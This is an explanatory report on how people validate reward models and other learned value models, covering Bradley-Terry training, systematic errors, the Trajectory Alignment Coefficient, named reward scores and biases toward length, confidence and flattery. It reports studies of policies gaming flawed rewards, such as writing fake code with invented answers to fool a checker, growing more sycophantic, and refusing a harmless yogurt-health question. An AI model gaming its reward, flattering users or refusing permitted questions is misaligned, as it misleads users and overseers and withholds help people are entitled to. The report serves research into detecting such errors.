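# Human validation of learned value models: finding systematic errors and representing different views

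## What is a learned value model, and what does it mean to validate one?

A learned value model is a computer system that learns from human judgements to score or rank outcomes by how good people would judge them. The best-known kind is the reward model, which companies use to train chatbots. It takes a prompt and a possible answer and returns one number, the reward. Further training then makes a language model more likely to give answers with high rewards. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

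A policy produces far more answers during training than people could read, so developers need a reward model to score them. The reward model is a model of human judgement, and validating it means checking whether its scores match what people care about closely enough for how the scores will be used.

Some value models are unrelated to chatbots. Researchers may fit a statistical model to a person's moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Others organise written values into an explicit structure, such as a moral graph, which links values according to which one people judge wiser in a given situation. This report mainly covers reward models, and how they learn explains much about how they go wrong.

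### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write a good one, so developers train reward models on comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's reactions to chatbot answers. A user asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. A reward model learns from many thousands of such records. Its developers start with a base model, which is a language model already trained to predict text, and replace its last layer, which produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

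To connect choices with numbers they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a person chooses a. If a scores higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and if it scores higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model scores a higher by 1 and the person chose a, training widens the gap a little. If the person chose b, which the model had given only a 27% probability, training narrows the gap with a correction nearly three times as strong.

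This formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. The formula also gives each answer a single score for all readers. If 60% of people always prefer a and 40% always prefer b, the best fit puts a's score about 0.4 above b's. The difference would be the same if everyone chose a six times in ten. The scores alone therefore cannot distinguish a divided population from one with a mild shared preference, and a policy trained to maximise the score will tend to give everyone answer a, including the people who always prefer b.

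In the last stage, the policy trains against the finished reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task.

### Why held-out accuracy is not validation

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training. The share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. This test is easy to run and detects a model that has learned nothing, but it counts every mistake equally.

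Two reward models can both be 90% accurate on 100 held-out comparisons but make different kinds of mistakes. One might make ten mistakes with no visible pattern, such as overrating a muddled recipe or underrating a correct sum. The other might make all ten on pairs in which one answer flatters the user and the other is honest, scoring the flattering answer higher every time.

A systematic error is a mistake in a consistent direction, tied to some feature of the case, and it does not average out over many cases. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes it from random error. Given whether an answer is truly good or bad, a random error is equally likely for any question and answer, while the chance of a systematic error depends on the particular question and answer. This matters for training because a policy can learn to produce the features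 that lead to systematic errors, but it cannot learn to produce random ones.

The arithmetic is simplest in best-of-N, a procedure in which the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose one in ten of the policy's answers is flattering, and the reward model always scores flattery above honesty. The winning answer is then honest only if all N answers are honest, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power N. The user gets flattery 10% of the time with one answer, 34% with four, and 81% with sixteen, even though the reward model and its 90% accuracy stay the same.

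Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised case in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. A higher β means that training favours high-reward answers more strongly. If flattering answers score 1 point more than honest ones, and answers otherwise score the same, a policy that starts with 10% flattery reaches 23% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3. The model with scattered mistakes also does some damage, because selection sometimes picks a bad answer with an inflated score. But the inflated answers to different questions have nothing in common, so the policy has no consistent pattern to learn from them.

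Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user states a mistaken belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers got the higher average score. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because optimisation favoured whichever kind of answer already scored higher, a reviewer needs to know the direction of a model's errors as well as their number.

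Direct evidence on the two kinds of error comes from a neighbouring field, in which a program, rather than a learned reward model, checks whether answers are correct. Egashira and colleagues trained language models on decimal sums and planted errors in the checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final results much the same. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write something that looked like computer code, with an invented result at the end. Correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, when the policy had not yet found the trigger. When the checker instead rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped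 using that format and caught up, with little lasting harm.

That last result is less reassuring for value models than for arithmetic. A policy can stop writing its arithmetic in a particular notation without harm, but if a reward model underrates a way of speaking or a moral outlook, a policy that learns to avoid it loses something that some people wanted.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey, which mostly covers answer checkers and language models used as judges, that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors can also do harm. In one study they describe, a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without flips, but a different model collapsed at 30%. Learned reward models normally give the same answer the same score each time, so their errors are not random.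 Calling these errors "scattered" means only that they show no pattern in the features people have checked.

The choice of test cases can also hide an error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies trained with most of the weight on harmlessness that refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave such refusals high scores, while another reward model not used in training gave them low scores. The flaw did not show on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was the right response, so testing the reward model only on such prompts would have missed it.

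Two experiments differ on how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by randomly flipping different shares of the labels in one training set, and treated each in turn as the ground truth. Accuracy and policy quality had a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning, and reward models of similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used 13 existing reward models to train four small language models and found a much weaker link. Even with accuracy measures they had refined for the purpose, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The experiments differ in many ways, but part of the gap may arise because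 random flips produce models with similar kinds of error, whereas reward models from different developers each have their own systematic errors. Both teams used a reward model in place of true human judgement, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well accuracy predicts policy quality as people would judge it.

Some of the mismatch is harmless. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that a wrong score barely matters if it falls on an answer the policy almost never gives. Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show a reward model that gave −3.0312 to a false but well-formatted explanation of autumn leaves and −3.0468 to a plain, correct one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that is only a 50.4% preference for the false explanation, yet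 it counts as a full mistake. Conversely, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can put every pair in the right order and still train a policy extremely slowly if the scores of the likely answers are too close together.

### What a reviewer can hold the model to

The flattery example assumes that the people behind the held-out comparisons preferred the honest answers. If they had a weakness for flattery themselves, the model that overrates flattery would get those ten pairs right as well, and its accuracy would rise to 100%. A test built from choices by the same people who trained the model cannot reveal an error that they share. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, a reward model learns its lean towards agreement from people who tend to choose agreement over correction.

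A rater judges which answers are better, and these judgements become data for training or testing a value model. A reviewer examines the trained model, or the behaviour of a policy trained on it, and decides whether the model is right to score answers as it does. One person may do both jobs at different times. A panel is a group of reviewers whose verdict is meant to represent a wider population.

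A reviewer also needs a standard to judge by. The most familiar is prediction, or how well the model forecasts people's judgements. Held-out accuracy measures this, but only as an average. A more demanding standard is endorsement, which is met if people who see the model or its verdicts, and have time to reflect, agree that it represents what they care about. The third standard is coverage, which is met if the model holds for every group it is meant to serve. Coverage needs its own check because the pooled result can be good even when the result for a small group is bad.

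A model can accurately predict even one person's choices without that person endorsing it. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that do not fit the simple weighted sums common in models of moral choice. A weighted-sum model might pick the same patient as the person in most cases but rest on reasons the person would reject. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, so a model that perfectly predicted their first answers would have described views they no longer held. Conversely, someone who knows that their snap choices are erratic may prefer a model that departs from those choices.

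The comparisons also don't determine everything a model values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, starting from different base models. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, one model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the other to versions of "Freedom". People might well endorse one of these and not the other, and the models' shared data doesn't help in choosing between them.

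A model can predict preferences well on a standard test and still fall short on coverage. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on a standard set of comparisons, then on the same comparisons after software had rewritten them in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sounds. The most accurate model got 89% right on the original texts and 4 points less on the rewritten ones. All 17 did worse on the rewritten texts, by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. However, the researchers kept the correct answers from the original texts and did not have speakers of African American Language judge the rewritten pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the models work less well on that group's language, but it does not show how well they reflect what its members value.

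Opinion surveys come closer to answering that question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The overall match with people depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was much more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. Switching to a reward model with a better overall match may therefore improve the fit for every group while leaving mostly the same groups the worst matched.

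## What can reviewers be shown, and how well do they judge it?

The reward model behind a chatbot contains billions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from reading them whether the model favours flattery, so reviewers have to judge something smaller. If the value model is simple enough, they can read its formula. Otherwise, its developers can show them separate scores for qualities such as honesty, examples ranked by reward, pairs of cases that differ slightly, or the behaviour of a policy trained on the model. Most experiments on how well people judge such evidence use simple robot tasks and games, because researchers can work out the right answer and compare it with what people say.

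### Reading the formula

A readable reward function is usually a weighted sum, as Sanneman, Tucker and Shah explain in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023):

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature of the situation s, such as the distance to a target, and its weight w sets how much that feature counts. A reviewer can easily see which features the function rewards and which it penalises, but it is harder to see what behaviour earns the highest total. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for every step it spends next to its goal and 10 points for reaching it, which ends the task. Both numbers look sensible, but if the task can last 200 steps, the robot earns far more by waiting beside the goal than by going straight to it.

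In small problems, people without AI expertise can work out what behaviour a reward function will produce. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people a table of the points that a robot or a self-driving car would get for its actions, and asked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Writing a table was harder. Another 15 people filled in tables to produce a given behaviour, and 47% of those tables worked. The tasks had only six or seven facts to keep track of and no element of chance, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

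Specialists did worse on a problem that involved chance and delayed effects. For *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) recruited 11 people who had studied or worked in reinforcement learning. In the task, a simulated agent on a grid of 16 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, tries to spend as little time hungry as possible. It cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's preferences. They could also look at the expert's ranking of 12 example runs, with video clips.

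With this material alone, participants picked the function that trained the better policy 65% of the time on average, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Rani and colleagues asked which behaviour fits a table, while Muslimani and colleagues asked which of two functions would train the better policy and deliberately included functions with numbers of very different sizes. Because the tasks differed, the result does not mean that specialists are worse at this than beginners.

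### Watching a trained policy

An alternative is to train a policy on the value model and watch what it does. A reviewer who sees a robot linger beside its goal can tell that something is wrong without calculating anything. Watching is also the most direct way to see what behaviour the scores produce in training, including behaviour nobody thought to put in a test set.

Reviewers can judge a value model by the behavior of a policy trained on it, but every change to the value model then requires more training. A policy's failure can also mislead them, because the cause may be poor training rather than a flawed value model. Good behavior can mislead them just as easily, because the training may have been too short or too weak to find a loophole in the reward that a stronger run would find.

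To tell these faults apart, developers have to train many times under different conditions and see which problems persist. Muslimani and colleagues did 540 training runs for each reward function to establish which ones were better, using three learning methods, 18 combinations of settings for each method, and ten random starting points. Their test world had 16 squares, and few developers could train a chatbot that many times. Developers who tune a reward using only one training set-up risk what Muslimani and colleagues call reward overfitting, in which the reward works with that set-up but fails with another.

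Even a faithful sample of behaviour shows only how a policy acts in the sampled situations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that people have trouble predicting from a few recorded runs how a policy will act in other situations. They may simply assume that a new version of a policy is better than the old one.

### Comparing rankings with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Reviewers can avoid the training problem by testing a value model on behaviour that already exists. They rank examples by preference, and their ranking is compared with the order given by the value model's scores. The examples can be a chatbot's answers or a robot's trajectories, which are records of everything that happened in one attempt at a task.

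Muslimani and colleagues turn this comparison into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). First, a person says which trajectory in each pair they prefer. The researchers then work out each trajectory's return, which is the total reward it would earn, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. For every pair that the person judged, they check whether the preferred trajectory has the higher return. Finally, they count the matches and mismatches and apply a formula that statisticians have long used to compare rankings:

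TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0, and a crash returns −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so the reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. They agree with the reward function on the other five of the six pairs, and there are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about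 0.67.

Because the mismatch concerns the gamble, a reviewer would first suspect the penalty for a crash. If a crash returned −100, the gamble would return −1, staying parked would rank above it, and the coefficient would rise to 1. If a crash returned exactly −90, the gamble and staying parked would both return 0. The reward function would then tie two options between which the person has a preference, and the coefficient would be 5 / √(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

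When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy (the share of pairs in the right order) minus one. It therefore counts every mismatch equally, as held-out accuracy does. Accepting a one-in-ten risk of a crash lowers the coefficient no more than misjudging which of two safe drives is slightly smoother.

The coefficient does remove one source of confusion. Multiplying every reward by 100 makes a formula look very different, but it doesn't change the order of the returns, so the coefficient stays the same. Muslimani and colleagues prove this. They also prove that the coefficient stays the same when designers add a common kind of bonus to speed up learning, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of situations.

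The choice of examples matters more. If every trajectory shows a car on an empty motorway, a perfect coefficient provides no evidence about how the reward function scores driving near pedestrians. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied behaviour from policies partly trained on different reward functions. In their food-and-water task, the coefficients from 12 trajectories closely tracked those from 1,200, but a task with more kinds of situation would presumably need more examples.

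### What the coefficient did for practitioners

When the 11 practitioners also chose between reward functions with the coefficient on screen, their average success rate rose from 0.65 to 0.93. It was 0.95 when they also had a chart comparing the expert's ranking with the one each reward function produced. Three of the 11 made no mistakes even without the coefficient or chart. The practitioners found the work easier with the coefficient, rating its burden at 1.96 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.19 without it. Most preferred the version with the chart, and one explained that it showed exactly which trajectories were ranked differently.

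The jump to 0.93 probably overstates how much the coefficient would help in practice. The researchers, not a real expert, ranked the 12 trajectories by the time the agent spent without hunger, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. The preferences behind the coefficient therefore had no errors and matched the final test, and participants could do well by choosing the function with the higher coefficient. Real reviewers make mistakes and sometimes change their answers, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could then mislead. The sample was also tiny, and participants only had to choose between two finished functions.

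A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), addressed some of these limits. Eleven practitioners set the reward function's eight weights themselves in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. After every change of weights, all participants could see the returns of both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

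Policies trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were so small that one person could change the averages a lot. The 20% average and its standard error would result if one of the five participants without the coefficient had found weights that nearly always worked and the other four had found weights that almost never did.

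The finding is still informative, because the group without the coefficient could have calculated it from the returns on their screens. Putting that information into one number seems to have helped people use it. The work was still slow, with participants changing the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it. More than a third of the landings failed even in the better group. Muslimani and colleagues concluded that reward models should instead be trained to maximise the coefficient directly. The coefficient would then no longer be an independent check, at least on the pairs used for training.

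### Which explanations people understand

Before the coefficient, researchers spent several years trying other ways to explain a reward function. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah argued that people could teach a robot their goals faster if they could see which parts of those goals it had not yet learned.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward function to people. As the number of features in the reward function grew, people understood it less well and found the task more demanding. Telling people the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of the information also increased their mental effort. The next best approach was abstraction, which groups related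 features so that people have fewer things to keep in mind. In the more complex settings, people found abstractions less tiring and rated them more highly.

In her thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), Sanneman analysed several ways of measuring how well a person's idea of a reward function matches the real one, and found that they fell into two groups, which test different kinds of understanding. Feature measures test whether the person knows what counts and how much, while policy measures test whether they know what behaviour the reward function favours. Someone can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, a reader of the robot's points table might know both numbers but not notice that the robot gains by waiting.

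Sanneman, Tucker and Shah measured both kinds of understanding in online experiments. In the first, 51 people saw coloured maps of a grid on which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. The maps merged squares into between one and eight regions, some following the real rewards closely and others hardly at all. Participants ranked features by importance and then drew what they thought was the best path. The researchers scored the path by how much reward it lost:

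score = 1 − (best return − participant's return) / (best return − worst return)

If the best path returned 10, the worst −10 and the participant's 5, the score would be 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

People did worse when a map represented the rewards less accurately. On a grid with random rewards, the rank correlation between the map's error and people's understanding was −0.83 for the ranking of features and −0.68 for the paths. More detailed maps were more tiring, with a correlation of 0.53 between detail and workload. On a grid where the rewards changed smoothly from square to square, the same link was weak and not statistically significant.

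In a second experiment, 47 people had to infer the rewards of colours. More accurate explanations again helped them rank the features, but this time explanation accuracy had no significant link to how well they chose a path. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that their pictures of the colour groups were too complicated. The result suggests testing review material by asking people to predict the model's behaviour, since people who can correctly say what a model values may still predict its behaviour poorly.

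All these explanations assume a reward function with a known structure. Counterfactual cases can be used with any value model, including a neural network, because they need only its scores. The reviewer sees one case, then a changed version of it, and compares the two rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that gets a reward of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving. The reward function might penalise swerving itself, or it might penalise getting closer to the other lane, which the swerving car also did. One pair can suggest a hypothesis, but the reviewer needs further pairs that separate swerving from closeness to test it.

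Wehner and colleagues wrote a program to find informative pairs of behaviours. It picks a moment in a recorded behaviour and searches for a different series of actions from there. It favours pairs in which the two behaviours are similar, short and realistic but have very different rewards. They tried it on a learned reward function for a simulated rescue from a burning building.

Wehner and colleagues tested these explanations on a small neural network, not on people. They trained the network on 800 explanations and tested how well it predicted the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. That was much better than with randomly generated pairs, but it left most of the reward function unexplained after more examples than a reviewer would want to read. The network also gained little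 from short explanations, whereas people can compare only a few differences at a time. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not show whether the explanations would help a person. Counterfactual pairs have since become more useful for reward models that score text, where programs can generate and search large numbers of them.

### Does a score called "honesty" measure honesty?

Some developers try to make a large reward model readable by having it produce several named scores. The best-known example is ArmoRM, a public reward model built on a language model with 8 billion parameters. It gives each answer 19 scores, with labels such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) reports that the 19 qualities come from several datasets with different rating schemes. A second, smaller network uses the prompt to assign each score a weight, and the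 weights add up to one. ArmoRM combines the weighted scores, with a correction for bias, into the final reward.

The named scores let a reviewer ask why one answer beat another, which a single number does not allow. They can still mislead, first because their weights change with the prompt. An honesty score of 0.9 adds 0.27 to the total before the correction if honesty has a weight of 0.30, but only 0.018 if the weight is 0.02. A high honesty score may therefore barely affect the reward. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, warns that for this reason no single summary of what ArmoRM favours holds for every prompt.

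The second problem is whether the labels are accurate. An informal 2026 audit by a single researcher first measured correlations between scores across 1,600 answers and found 0.86 for honesty and safety, and 0.94 for helpfulness and correctness. These correlations might mean that the scores reflect one general impression of quality, or that the safe answers in that collection really were the honest ones.

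The audit then compared the scores with human choices, and the results depended heavily on the test data. On 800 pairs from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the honesty score was higher for the preferred answer 57% of the time and the safety score 52%, close to chance. On RewardBench, whose 2,985 pairs mostly test particular abilities, 17 of the 19 scores, including honesty, were higher for the preferred answer at least 65% of the time.

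Neither result shows whether the labels are right. An accurate measure of verbosity will predict choices poorly if people often prefer the shorter answer, and on the first dataset the verbosity score predicted only 39% of choices correctly. If the preferred answers are better in most respects, a score that measures general quality will predict choices well whatever label it is given.

A fairer test uses pairs that differ mainly in the labeled quality. The audit used such pairs, built from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities. In each pair, the answers differed by at least 2 points on one quality and by at most 1 on the others. The verbosity score now picked the more verbose answer in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity score picked the more complex one in 86% of 35 pairs. These two labels seem accurate.

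The helpfulness label did less well. On 200 pairs of answers that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the more helpful answer 67% of the time, and the safety score picked it 71% of the time. The gap is only eight pairs and could be chance. But if the safety score detects helpfulness about as well as the helpfulness score does, reviewers can't safely assume that either score measures the quality it is named for.

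Whether ArmoRM's honesty score measures honesty remains an open question, because honesty was not among the five qualities that people rated in HelpSteer2. The audit never tested the score on pairs of answers that differed mainly in honesty. Such a test would need pairs in which the more honest answer is less appealing, such as accurate bad news and a comforting falsehood of the same length and tone. Until someone runs this test, a high honesty score from ArmoRM is weak evidence that an answer is honest.

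*Multi-Head ProbeRM* describes a simpler design that takes the unweighted average of five scores. Each score contributes one-fifth of its value to the reward, so a reviewer can account for the whole total. However, every quality counts the same whether the user wants a poem or the right dose of a medicine. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether each score measures the quality it is labeled with, and testing this would need a separate set of targeted pairs for each score.

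## Which systematic errors do reviews find?

Reviews of reward models have found three main kinds of systematic error. Some models reward a surface feature, such as length or a confident tone, as if it were quality. Some favour values that came from the base model and that nobody chose. Others match the opinions of some groups better than those of others. The evidence is firmest for surface features, because researchers can often change the form of an answer while keeping its content the same. Values and opinions have no correct answers to check against, so the evidence about them requires more interpretation.

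### How much does each feature count?

People who choose between two answers usually don't record their reasons. If the chosen answers in a dataset tend to be both safer and better written, a reward model can learn to reward either quality. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used statistics to separate the two. It calls the qualities that developers want the model to learn "target features" and those it may learn by accident "spoiler features".

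Their data were 160,800 pairs of conversations that the AI company Anthropic had published for training helpful and harmless chatbots. A language model, GPT-4-turbo, read each conversation and marked which of 19 features it had. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the two targets. The 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then fitted an equation to the rewards:

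reward = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the conversation has it and 0 if not. The constant α is different for each prompt, so an easy or unpleasant prompt doesn't distort the result. Revel and colleagues call each β a feature imprint, the number of points by which the reward rises when that feature is present and the others stay the same. Suppose that, compared with a harmful, clumsy answer, a harmful, eloquent one scores 1 point more and a harmless, eloquent one scores 3 points more. The imprint is then 1 for eloquence and 2 for harmlessness. Real scores don't fit exactly, so the regression finds the imprints that leave the smallest errors.

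Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The developers trained the first on general question-answering and summarising data, and the second on the same data plus Anthropic's. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first model to 2.09 in the second, as intended. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, but was still almost two-fifths as large as that of harmlessness. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.81 gives an eloquent answer a 69% chance of beating a plain one that is otherwise the same.

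Many people want well-written answers, so an imprint of 0.81 is not an error in itself. A reviewer has to decide whether eloquence should count that much. To look for clearer mistakes, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. They looked only at pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with people's original choices fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only changes in sentiment reliably predicted new mistakes. The odds of a new mistake rose by 13% when the chosen answer became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small but hard to defend, since a more cheerful tone doesn't make an answer safer or more useful.

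The second reward model ranked 26% of all pairs differently from people, including 8% that the first had ranked as people did. Some of these mismatches may be mistakes by the raters. GPT-4-turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as showing no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. Where it did label a difference, its choice matched the raters' on 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as people did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand and often could not tell the two answers apart, which suggests that the data are noisy. But the reward models and GPT-4-turbo might also share a bias, which more labels from language models could not rule out. Some labels also changed when a different language model did the labelling, and the method has no systematic way to find spoiler features that nobody listed.

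### Length, hedging and flattery in leading models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) wrote or altered answers so that they differed in a chosen feature, whereas the regression uses whatever answers a dataset contains. Most of the questions had known correct answers. The team tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of a public ranking, three from the developer Skywork and one from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

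The test for length bias used school mathematics problems. Each had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by padding should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether that correct answer is short or wordy.

The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 84% of the time when it was wordy but did no better than chance when it was concise. It rewarded length and could hardly judge the mathematics. The four newer models had the opposite fault. AllenAI's model chose the correct answer 81% of the time when it was concise and only 56% of the time when it was wordy. The newer models' developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

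The newer models do not penalise length everywhere. On RewardBench2, a broad set of test answers, their rewards still rose with length (rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), though longer answers may be better on many of those prompts. A single figure for length bias would therefore mislead a reviewer, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of an answer. A reward model might reasonably prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, but it should score both above a wrong answer. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also rewarded misplaced confidence. Given two copies of the same wrong answer to a mathematics question, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged copy higher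 less than 1% of the time. Training on such scores strongly rewards a policy for sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a user's suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option. They counted only questions that the reward model had got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it highest between 24% and 63% of the time. AllenAI's model did so 58% of the time, but it chose the correct answer more than 99% of the time when the user suggested it, so a reviewer who tested only correct suggestions would have missed the error.

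The table gives the results for all five models. The accuracy columns show how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise answers | Accuracy, wordy answers | Accuracy lost to hedging | Sided with user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 9 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79% | 68% | 31 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85% | 71% | 23 points | 24% |
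| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81% | 56% | 23 points | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75% | 68% | 27 points | 31% |

Fein and colleagues also found two errors that researchers had not previously described in reward models. One is that accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on where the correct answer appeared in the list. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer came last, and the other four did better when it came first. In one test on mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama-based model was 24 points more accurate with the correct answer first than with it last, but the gap was only 2 points on general-knowledge questions.

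The other error is that reward models favor or penalize the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 chatbot answers and measured how predictable each one was to ten language models. For each language model, they subtracted the answer's typical predictability to the other nine, which gave a rough measure of how much the text resembled that model's own writing. They then compared this measure with the rewards. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with at least one language model's style. Squaring these figures suggests that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards in those cases. Part of this may be legitimate, since text that resembles a capable model's writing may also be better.

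### Which errors does a simple correction remove?

Just before a reward model gives its score, it has converted the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and its last layer adds these up with fixed weights. Fein and colleagues looked for a pattern in the list that tracks the unwanted feature. For length, they averaged the lists for wordy answers, averaged the lists for concise ones, and took the difference. Scaled to a length of one, this difference is a direction, p. They then removed the part of each list, h, that lies along it:

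h′ = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the list extends in the direction p. Suppose the list has only two numbers, which the last layer weights by 0.5 and 1. The first number tracks wordiness, so p = (1, 0). A concise answer with the list (3, 4) gets a reward of 5.5, and a padded version with the list (6, 4) gets 7. After the correction, both lists become (0, 4), so both answers get 4. The developers don't have to retrain the model, and for most of the datasets Fein and colleagues needed only 500 examples to find the direction.

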